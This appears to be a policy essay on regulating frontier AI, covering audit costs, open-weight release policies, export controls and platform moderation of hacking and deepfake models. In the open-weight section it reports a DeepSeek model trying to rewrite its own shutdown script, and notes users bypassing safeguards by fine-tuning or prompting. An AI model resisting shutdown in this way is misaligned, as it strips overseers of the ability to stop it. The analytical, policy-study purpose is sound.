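American controls on dangerous pathogens are closer to a capability trigger. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, any laboratory that holds a listed organism or toxin, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, must register, whatever its size. The government screens staff who have access, and inspectors can arrive unannounced. Laboratories need approval to transfer a listed agent, and the recipient must also be registered. Small amounts of some toxins are exempt, which spares laboratories that could not do much harm.

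Small laboratories comply with these rules, so heavy duties on small organisations are possible when the danger is specific and the list is clear. But the programme covers fewer than 300 organisations, because few people want to work with pathogens such as anthrax. Many people want a model that is good at programming, and such a model may also be good at hacking. A laboratory can identify an organism with a standard test, whereas a developer may need a five-month project to find out whether its model is dangerous. Unlike a vial, a model can also be sent over the internet.

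The programme's renewal schedule might carry over better than its strictness. Its registrations last at most three years. If the agency in the example reviewed each of its 400 developers once every three years, it would do about 133 reviews a year and could spend 240 hours on each.

### Ways to bring the cost down

Self-certification is the cheapest option. A developer runs the required test, signs a statement of the result and faces punishment if the statement is false. Suppose the agency spends half its time checking every developer's statement for 40 hours and the other half on eight full reviews chosen at random. If the short check exposes half of all false statements, the chance of getting caught rises from 4% to 51%, and the fine needed to deter a $2 million evasion falls to about $4 million. If it exposes only a tenth, the chance is about 12% and the fine $17 million, which is still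 a big improvement. The short check has to include something hard to fake, such as rerunning a few of the tests, because a regulator that only reads the paperwork will mostly catch developers who prepare it badly.

Sharing tests would spread the cost of building them. If a simulated network cost $2 million to build and $5,000 to use, a developer that built its own would pay $2,005,000, while a hundred developers sharing one would pay $25,000 each. Automating the runs would lower the $5,000, though someone would still have to investigate strange results. Replacing a $200,000 test with a $25,000 one would cut the start-up's yearly bill from $700,000 to $525,000. A standard safety framework that small developers could adopt with few changes might save the start-up nearly as much again.

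California is relying on private auditors. SB 813, which Newsom has signed, directs the state to certify independent organisations to verify models by January 2028. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the register doesn't start until 2029 and that neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or auditor. Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised on the state's November recommendations, has long argued for "regulatory markets", in which private companies compete to provide regulatory services.

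If ten licensed auditors reviewed the 400 developers, the state's twenty reviewers would only have to watch the auditors, and could examine each of them more than once a year. But the 400 full reviews would still take 800,000 hours, or $125 million a year at California's price per position, and the developers would now pay for them. Each would owe over $300,000, mostly as another fixed cost. Developers would also choose their own auditors, which would encourage them to pick the cheapest, as Bullock predicted for Anthropic's draft. Having the agency assign auditors would remove that incentive, but small developers would still need a simpler audit or a subsidy.

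A safe harbour protects developers from some lawsuits if they pass an audit. SB 813 offers a mild form, since a court may treat an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the company's liability. This protection is worth least to the developers that are hardest to inspect. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage. A company that could pay the full amount expects to lose $5 million, so it would buy a $300,000 audit that removed the risk of a lawsuit. A start-up with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $100,000, less than the price of the audit. Requiring developers to carry insurance would change this, if insurers were willing to sell it.

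A regulator could also make developers' customers do some of the checking instead of inspecting every developer itself. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a national register of the most advanced models, which Hadfield first proposed in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to pass any particular test. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that a new employee may legally work. A developer that hid from the government would therefore have to hide from its customers too. The government could halt sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

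Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly set the threshold just above the largest model of the time, so their register would not have covered the start-up. But disclosure is cheap enough that a legislature could extend it to much smaller models than it could a testing duty. The scheme works best on developers that want business customers. It does little about models that people download for free, and criminals have no reason to check the register.

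The same reasoning supports placing duties on the few companies that most developers depend on to reach users, such as hosting platforms and cloud services. If five of these carried most of the traffic, twenty reviewers could fully review each one about three times a year, even if the number of developers using them grew from 400 to 40,000.

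## Open-weight models under each kind of rule

Yearly reviews and fines can change how a company runs a model on its own computers. They have much less effect once the company has published the model's weights, because the copies are on other people's machines.

### What publication changes

A developer that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair its safeguards and switch the model off. After the June 2026 export directive, Anthropic switched off Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for all customers because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

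No order can withdraw a model once its weights are published. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, nobody can recall the weights, and users can get around the built-in safeguards by training the model further or by finding prompts that lead it to ignore them.

Other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so people who download the model don't get them. In late November 2026 the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Anyone who judged the downloadable model by tests of the filtered version would have underestimated how often it did this by a factor of more than three.

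Mistakes also last longer when the weights are public. Suppose tests miss a hacking ability that causes $10 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model and shuts it down after two months, the damage is $20 million. If the weights are public and stay useful to attackers for two years, the damage is $240 million. To keep the expected damage the same, the tests for the published model must be one-twelfth as likely to miss the ability. A regulator that could tolerate a 6% chance of a miss for the hosted model should accept at most 0.5% for the published one.

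Fining a developer after it publishes a model can still deter the next developer, if that developer has money and does business somewhere the regulator can collect. But a fine doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so any duty meant to keep a dangerous model out of circulation has to take effect before the developer uploads the weights.

### The days before the weights come out

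Some developers offer a model as a service shortly before they publish its weights, and a regulator could use that gap. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability in between, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, went on sale on 23 October, and Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November.

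Eleven or twelve days is enough time to run an existing test, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours, but not to build a new test or hold a hearing about a disputed result. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would help because it could keep a covered developer's weights private for up to 45 days while the two sides argued, though it would achieve very little if issued a day after publication.

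A law could lengthen the gap between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights, and make that gap compulsory. If developers had to offer a model only as a service for 60 days before publishing it, officials would have time to test it and see how people misuse it. Honest users and criminals would both wait up to two months longer for the weights. A university laboratory with no paid service would need another arrangement, such as giving the testers a private copy.

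### What each design can ask of a publisher

| Trigger | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Company size | Reports, risk frameworks and emergency orders, for large developers within the country's reach | Incident reports, and orders about the developer's own service |
| Training compute | Testing and safeguards for any developer above the line that the law can reach | Withdrawal of the developer's own copy |
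| Dangerous capability | Testing and limits on release for any developer within reach whose model qualifies, if the regulator knows about the model | Duties on people who host, alter or use the model |

A company-size rule fits open-weight models awkwardly because the American companies it covers tend to release the fewest weights. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the leading laboratories don't release the weights of even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The start-up in Case 2 and the foreign laboratory in Case 3 are much more likely to release theirs, but the American size rules cover neither.

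A rule based on compute works better for the foreign laboratory, which the EU's AI Act covers without granting it the open-source exemption. But the Act may not stop the laboratory from uploading the model. If the laboratory has no European office, customers or bank account, the Commission may be unable to collect a fine. Europeans could also download the file from a site that the laboratory doesn't run.

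A capability rule would also cover the start-up's model, if somebody discovered what it could do. But once the model is published, every copy has the dangerous capability, so a law covering everyone who possessed one would cover a hobbyist with a copy on a laptop as well as a company selling it to thousands of customers. It makes more sense to cover people who supply the model to others, including the app maker in Case 4. The app maker's $1,000 alteration would no longer matter much, because coverage would depend on what the altered model can do.

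### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for deciding which weights to release. The policy separates approval for online services from approval for publishing weights, so a model that is safe enough to host may still be too dangerous to download. DeepSeek says it will test every model without the server-side filters before publishing it.

The policy classifies each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

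| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A "red-line" analysis of unacceptable risks, safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
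| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin |

Sorting by area makes sense because a model with mediocre general scores might still be the best at hacking. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

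The tiers are relative, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. A model that matches the best closed models at hacking starts in L3, falls to L2 once the closed models improve, and to L1 once somebody publishes a better open model, without becoming any safer. The red lines are supposed to stay fixed, which makes them the more important part of the policy. But L1 models don't need a red-line analysis, so if another company publishes a model that crosses a red line, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one under its standard procedure.

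Outsiders will have trouble checking the rest. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members from management and teams including safety, legal, product and operations, and that it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires its safety evaluators to be independent of the teams that manage releases, but the company writes the rules, applies them and can change them when a competitor publishes something better.

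A legislature could borrow the structure but replace the moving danger levels with fixed ones and the committee with an outside body. DeepSeek has at least shown that an open-weight developer can work with separate tests for publication, which the industry might otherwise have called unworkable.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous before publishing it. The company had noticed that its model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had intended to build a hacking model. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed both for that model and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

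Moonshot then measured the difference on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. It gave the model the source code, a short hint, and three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Developers rarely publish comparisons like this one, and the result is useful partly because it is disappointing. Without the removal, the new model would have gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3. The removal reduced that gain by fewer than ten points, about a sixth. Most of the hacking skill evidently comes with being good at programming, so a law requiring developers to remove all of it would probably ruin the model for ordinary work too.

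A few more attempts could also make up the difference. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed on 42.5% of single attempts and would need four or five attempts to reach the 90.5% that the other version reached in three. Real tasks vary, and some may be beyond the model however many attempts it gets, so the gap is probably harder to close than this estimate suggests. The scores also don't measure how much further training it would take to restore the missing skill.

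Still, the removal may have affected the model's rank more than its absolute ability. With a score of 90.5%, the model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test, but at 81% it scored below DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek's policy had applied and this had been the only test, the removal would have lowered the model's hacking ability from at least L2 to L1.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", in Maier's paraphrase. It said the released model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objected that outsiders couldn't check this, which was true in October. AISI later found that the model matched an Anthropic model from June, which supports Moonshot's claim.

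### How much one more release adds

Moonshot's defence is a version of the *marginal-risk* argument that a release should be judged by what it adds to what people can already get. If an equally capable model is already free to download, forbidding a second one mostly punishes its developer, because attackers will use the first.

Government tests of Kimi K3 show that whether a model adds to existing capabilities depends on which models it is compared with. Kimi K3 scored 32% on writing working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so it added something to what anyone could download. But it added nothing to what the best comparison models could do on 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice, while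 those models did so on 20 tasks on average.

But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary criminal can't easily get a leading closed model with its safeguards off. The fairest comparison is with what an attacker can get, which is other published models and closed models with their safeguards on.

The damage a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would have published an equally capable model. In the earlier example of a model that causes $10 million of damage a month, if another developer would have published its equal three months later, the release adds $30 million of damage. The other $210 million would have happened anyway. This is a good reason to worry less about the second release than the first.

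The argument fails when several developers use it at once. Suppose five companies are each about to publish such a model, and each expects the others to do so within three months. Each concludes that its own release adds very little damage, so all five publish, and the full $240 million of damage follows. A law covering all five can prevent this outcome, which no company can avoid by deciding alone.

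Small steps also add up, as they could have under SB 1047's definition of a hazardous capability. Seven steps of eight points, like the one from 24% to 32%, would take the best open model from 24% to 80% without any single release adding much. A law that uses marginal risk should therefore fix the baseline at a date, for example by comparing new models with what people could do with the models available on 1 January 2026. The date could be moved forward once defenders had dealt with the dangers that arose between the old date and the new one.

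### Whether open models are the immediate danger

New dangers have mostly appeared first in closed models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and the models that solved Zero Energy were all OpenAI's. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 had relevant skills for finding flaws but did not achieve a confirmed security impact with them. A regulator with twenty staff could reasonably start with closed models.

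This argument helps in deciding where to look this month, but it is a poor basis for a statute because open models are improving quickly. On Moonshot's own test, its open models went from 33% to 81% in a little over three months. Irregular also found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models. If a legislature waited for open models to become the main danger, somebody would probably have published the weights before it finished the law.

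### Holding back weights above a danger line

A developer can later reverse a mistaken decision to withhold a model, but not a mistaken decision to publish it. When the possible harm is severe, this is a strong reason for regulators to prohibit publishing models above a stated level of danger, even if they allow the same developer to sell monitored access.

Restrictions on open-weight models can also hurt defenders. A hospital or bank that can't send its code to an outside company could look for flaws in it with a downloaded model. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that policymakers should keep a mix of open and proprietary models, partly so that defensive tools spread widely. Moonshot makes a similar point about old software that rarely gets a security review.

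The limit on publishing models with hacking capabilities may only need to last until defenders have used closed models to find and fix flaws, so a model that was too dangerous to publish in January may be acceptable in July. This argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine or a stockpile of masks takes longer to prepare than a software patch. It would make sense to review the hacking limit often and to move the biological one only when there is evidence of better protection.

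A limit that only one company observes mostly delays the risk until another company publishes a similar model. The American debate has often focused on Chinese models, but MacCarthy's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues for handling their risks like any other model's, through mandatory safety testing. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but rejects exempting them, and would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. That seems right, though the risks of a published model have to stay at acceptable levels whatever changes users make to it.

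### What export controls can reach

Governments have also tried to control models as exports. Khawam argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, the places where a government can stop something before it spreads. The file is no longer a chokepoint once it is public.

Regulators can still control a model's weights before the developer publishes them. But a public upload reaches every country at once, so requiring a licence to export the weights to even one country amounts to requiring a licence to publish them. The Biden administration avoided this in its January 2025 rule, which controlled some closed weights but excluded any that were publicly released, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. Taken at face value, that arrangement was perverse, because a developer might need permission to send its weights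 to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide.

Licensing publication would also raise a constitutional problem. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include protections for speech even if they don't. American courts generally expect such systems to have clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. This could matter for the FRONTIER Act, because a developer could bring only constitutional claims against a provisional order.

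Chips offer an earlier place to intervene. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive open-weight models. The size of the delay is easy to estimate. If better methods cut the compute a model needs by a factor of 2.5 a year, halving a laboratory's compute sets it back

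ln 2 / ln 2.5 = 0.76 years,

or about nine months. That is longer than the recent lag in hacking, so it would be worth having. But it slows every model the laboratory builds, including all the harmless ones, and it doesn't affect a laboratory that already has enough chips.

A government can also restrict foreigners' access to hosted models, as the US government did in June. This might slow distillation, but it is clumsy when a company can't tell who its customers are, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown showed. For open models, Just Security published an argument that identity checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse.

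The foreign laboratory's own government has the best chance of stopping a release. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software and restricting tools that find software flaws automatically. It is unclear whether such a rule would cover a general-purpose model that is good at both tasks. If it did, it could apply before a Chinese developer published the model, the one stage an American export rule can't reach.

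### A safe harbour in exchange for publishing

The Manhattan Institute, by contrast, wants American companies to publish more open-weight models. The leading laboratories have asked for protection from antitrust law, which they say they need to cooperate against security threats and the theft or distillation of their models. Under the institute's October 2026 proposal, a laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

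According to the proposal, developers now choose Chinese models largely because of price and because they can't plan around occasional American releases. In government tests the proposal cites, DeepSeek's models were far easier to manipulate than American ones. An American alternative that had passed an evaluation could be safer for the businesses that build on it, but it wouldn't make criminals give up the Chinese models.

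If American companies released the weights of year-old models, they would add little danger, but the models would be worse than the Chinese ones people can already download. Three-month-old models would attract users but might well make the best open-weight models better at hacking. The delay would therefore have to be between three months and a year, and removing hacking material as Moonshot does could make a newer model acceptable.

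The evaluation also gives a company a reason to want its model to fail if it wants the antitrust protection but doesn't want to publish the model, because failing lets it keep the model private without losing the protection. The law would need to require the company to try again with a safer version, or withdraw the protection after repeated failures.

### Who gains from restrictions

Leading American laboratories have a commercial reason to support limits on open weights. Stokel-Walker (2026) observes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that they are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their advantage. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation and is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, according to the International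 Center for Law and Economics. His argument is as much about investors' returns as about safety.

Open-weight developers have commercial interests too. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy of giving the weights away, selling products and services around them, and profiting from the resulting dependence. Even DeepSeek's caution could be profitable, since customers can only buy access to an unpublished model from DeepSeek.

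Whether a model can break into a power company doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The best evidence comes from government testers and from companies reporting against their own interests, as Moonshot did when it published an 81% score for a model it was about to give away. The accusation of commercial motives is a stronger objection to particular clauses, such as an expensive annual audit for every publisher, than to a danger threshold that applies to everyone.

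## Hosting platforms, cloud services and app stores as points of control

A regulator may find it hard to locate or fine the foreign laboratory in Case 3 and the app maker in Case 4, but both depend on other companies to reach users. A small number of services handle most published models, rented chips and app installations, and these services have offices, bank accounts and reputations to protect. Several have spent years trying to remove tools that make fake sexual images of real people. Their record is the best evidence on whether intermediaries could also control models that help with hacking or biological weapons.

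### From a published model to a finished app

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) sorts the technologies behind these images into 11 categories, from training data to payment companies. A hacking tool built on a published model could reach its buyers through a similar chain of technologies.

| Service | Examples | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
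| Model repository | Hugging Face, Civitai, GitHub | The file, its description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads | New downloads from its own site |
| Cloud company | Amazon | The customer's account, payments and use of chips, but usually not the work itself | The customer's access to its computers |
| Inference provider, which runs models for other people | Hugging Face's Spaces | Prompts and answers, if it scans them | Single requests as well as whole accounts |
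| App store | Apple's App Store, Google Play | The app, its description and its developer | New installations, and payments through the store |
| Search engine or advertising platform | Google Search, Meta | Search terms and advertisements | Easy discovery |
| Payment company | Visa, PayPal | The seller and the amounts | The seller's income |

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home deals only with the repository, but an app maker may need every service in the table, which gives a regulator many more chances to intervene.

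### Upload rules and gated access

Model repositories began with very few rules. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a 4chan forum known for far-right hatred and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, recount that the company had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers and turned off the features that let people use it without technical skill. Staff eventually blocked the model completely.

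One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale think a model is both a tool and a kind of content, which makes it harder to moderate than a video. A moderator can watch a video to see whether it breaks the rules, but can't tell from a file of weights what people will do with it. They found that the main laws on platforms and on AI at the time both left repositories to regulate themselves.

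GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, had already faced a similar problem with hacking tools. In 2021 it removed code for attacking Microsoft's own email servers, and security researchers complained. GitHub then rewrote its policy to allow research on working attacks, while keeping the power to restrict code that people are using in an ongoing attack. That policy is sensible for code that exploits one flaw, but much less helpful for a model that can write new attacks on request.

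A repository can also make people identify themselves and wait for approval before they download a model. This *gated access* would suit a hacking model that security researchers need, but one dishonest recipient can defeat it by sharing the model with others, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

### The Oxford study of deepfake models

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted downloadable models for depicting real people. Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with about 14.9 million downloads in total. The researchers also checked by hand 15,349 versions of two popular families of open image models on Civitai and Hugging Face. Over 2,000 were meant to depict identifiable people, and 96% of those depicted women. They also read the sites' rules and examined how hard such models are to make.

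Fine-tuning a model to depict a particular person is very easy. Most uploaders used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of adjustments to them. For example, if one layer of a model is a table of 3,000 by 3,000 numbers, or 9 million, LoRA might train two tables, one 3,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 3,000, and add their product to the original. The two tables hold 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many as the original. Online guides said training took as few as 20 pictures of the person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

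The study generated no images, so it inferred each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, though some descriptions made the purpose fairly obvious. One "celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The download figures don't show how many images people made or how many were sexual.

The sites' rules may have affected how common deepfake models were on each. Hugging Face prohibited content that depicted people without their explicit consent. Civitai prohibited suggestive images of real people on its pages, but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. Of the models checked by hand, about 18% of Civitai's were deepfake models, compared with 4% of Hugging Face's. However, the sites attract different users, and the study selected models from them in slightly different ways.

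Uploading was also concentrated. Half of the 2,804 people who had posted a "Celebrity" model had posted only one, while the other half accounted for 96% of the models. One account had posted 975. Banning the busiest uploaders should therefore greatly reduce uploads, at least until they open new accounts.

### What happens after a removal

Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025. Ding and colleagues report that users then copied over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai a few months earlier. Removal may have made most of the models harder to find, though some probably moved to places nobody counted.

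Hugging Face was slow to deal with the copies. In July 2025, Transformer sent the company a list of models that broke its rules, including one of an actress who looked like a teenager, according to its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed only some of the models and didn't ban the people who had uploaded the most.

Automatic blocking is harder for models than for pictures. A platform can recognise a known file by its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. But changing one of a model's billions of numerical weights produces a completely different hash without noticeably changing what the model can do. Image-matching systems can tolerate small changes to a picture, but a model repository would need some way to compare the weights themselves.

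Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, the small apps that run models on its computers. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their output for prohibited content, and none checked users' inputs. The researchers then gave the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated photograph of a woman and one plain request to undress her, and seven did so.

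They also set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which always returned an error and weren't advertised for sexual use, and logged 1,081 different requests in a week. About 73% were sexual. Of those, 83%, or roughly 650, asked to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% concerned a child. Some requests may have been one person rewording a failed request, so the 650 requests don't represent 650 people.

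The audit's 3% is the share of Spaces whose creators had written a check into the code. The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps* interprets it as the share of tools on which Hugging Face enforces its policy, but Hugging Face could also have removed other Spaces after complaints, which the audit didn't measure. The result from the seven models is stronger evidence that Hugging Face's safeguards were inadequate.

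### What app stores notice

"Nudify" apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Counts of these apps vary widely. In November 2025 Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation, found no apps made specifically for this purpose in the Apple and Google stores. In 2026 the Tech Transparency Project (cited by Ding and colleagues) counted 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue.

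Both counts could be right. The larger one covered any app that could undress people or put them in a bikini, whatever its advertised purpose, so its download total includes downloads by many people who never used an app that way. After press coverage, the stores removed dozens of the apps.

Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, compared what apps say with what they do. They found 420 apps by searching for "face swap" and could properly test 155. In each one, they tried to put four AI-generated faces onto AI-generated nude bodies. An app passed only if it refused all four attempts.

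| Store | Allowed all four | Allowed some | Refused all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 68 | 7 | 10 |
| Google | 41 | 9 | 20 |

None of the apps' descriptions mentioned making nude images, so a reviewer who read only the descriptions would have missed them all. Google's store did better than Apple's, perhaps because Google requires AI apps to block prohibited content and Apple has no specific rule of this kind. But 59% of the apps in Google's store still failed completely. Popular apps were no safer than obscure ones, which suggests that the stores weren't testing even their most popular apps.

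### Identity checks and payments

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do, and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

These checks could matter more for hacking than for deepfakes, because the largest language models need expensive hardware. Stored at half a byte each, Kimi K2.5's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill more than six 80-gigabyte chips, and few criminals own that many. But a model with 27 billion parameters, like Qwen 3.8, needs only about 14 gigabytes and would fit on a good gaming card. As small models improve, attackers will have less reason to rent hardware.

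A cloud company can learn who a customer is from an identity check, but not what the customer is doing. Running a model to break into a bank uses the chips in much the same way as running it to write a payroll program. An inference provider can check customers' requests, but that means reading their private work or having a program read it.

Payment companies could cut off a service's income. Ding and colleagues report that 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, PayPal and others in 2025, urging them to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools. Cutting off payments might work well against apps. In the face-swap study, 56% of the apps that allowed every nude image charged for the feature, compared with 30% of those that refused. Sellers can switch to cryptocurrency but would probably lose some customers.

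The services behind a website can be just as important. One audit found that Amazon or Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 nudify sites, and that 53 let people sign in with a Google account. MrDeepFakes, a site with over 650,000 users, stayed online through years of public criticism but closed in May 2025 after a service provider permanently withdrew.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

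European authorities first had to use more general laws against nudify services. Italy's data protection authority barred one such service, Clothoff, from processing Italian users' data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has specifically banned selling, supplying or using an AI system in the EU to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

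The ban also covers general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A ban only on apps *made* for nudification would have missed most of the face-swap apps. The rule has no revenue or compute threshold, so it works much like a capability trigger. A tiny developer has to prevent its tool from making these images, just as Google does. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

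The EU's ban on AI "nudification" had little visible effect on its first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports a study for Green members of the European Parliament that found nine of the ten leading sites still online that afternoon. One afternoon is far too short to judge a ban, but it is telling that the tenth site was governed by Estonian law and so within easy reach of the EU. The ten sites had over 38 million visits in October, only about a sixth of them from the EU, so a site could lose all its EU visitors and still have a business.

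On the day the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding such apps, according to its announcement, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. It did not name any model repository. The Next Web argues that this omission leaves a gap, because banning one app leaves the model behind it available for the next. The AI Act also treats a *model* as only one component of an AI *system*. A Hugging Face Space that edits visitors' photographs looks like a system, but a file of weights on its own probably doesn't, so it is unclear how far the ban covers repositories.

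### When a host is liable

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally protects a host from liability for illegal material that its users upload, as long as the host doesn't know about it. Once the host finds out, for instance from a clear notice, it must act quickly or can lose the protection. Governments can't require hosts to monitor everything they store. The largest services, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the wider risks they create. The Commission relied on that duty when it questioned the app stores.

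This arrangement depends on the material being illegal. After the December ban, someone who reports a nudify Space can point to a law it breaks, but it is legal to publish a model that is good at hacking. If a legislature prohibited publishing models above a stated level of hacking ability, reporting one would put the host under pressure to remove it. A capability rule for developers would make the existing law on hosts much more useful, even if that law stayed the same. Requiring hosts to test every upload would be riskier, since a court might see it as general monitoring.

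American hosts have stronger protection. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This blocks many civil claims and conflicting state laws, but not federal criminal law. A repository that stores a user's model probably has a good defence, but a host that runs the model has a less certain one, because its own computers help produce the answers.

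Congress has so far focused on images. The Take It Down Act makes platforms remove reported intimate images within 48 hours but doesn't cover the tools that make them. Ding and colleagues found that only 5 of 63 state laws on the subject explicitly targeted technology companies. In May 2026, Minnesota added another law of this kind, which forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting people use it to nudify images. State laws on dangerous models could conflict with Section 230 if they applied to hosts, so a federal law would be a safer way to impose a duty on repositories.

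### Finding a dangerous model that nobody has labelled

A deepfake model often has a celebrity's name in its title, but a model that can attack a power company may be accurately labeled a programming assistant. A host would have to test it to discover that capability, as the app stores should have tested the face-swap apps.

Testing for nude images is easy because one request gives a result in seconds that anyone can check. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automates this test for Hugging Face's Spaces. A hacking test such as Zero Energy takes many hours. A biological test is harder still, because confirming that a recipe for a weapon works is dangerous, and the host would have to employ people who could recognise a good recipe.

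Hugging Face had over 2.9 million models in July 2026. Giving each of them the hypothetical $2,000 first test from the earlier example would cost $5.8 billion. But most uploads are copies or alterations of a much smaller number of original models. Suppose 200 new originals a year score well enough in general to be worth checking, and 30 of those need the full $200,000 test. The bill would be

200 × $2,000 + 30 × $200,000 = $6.4 million.

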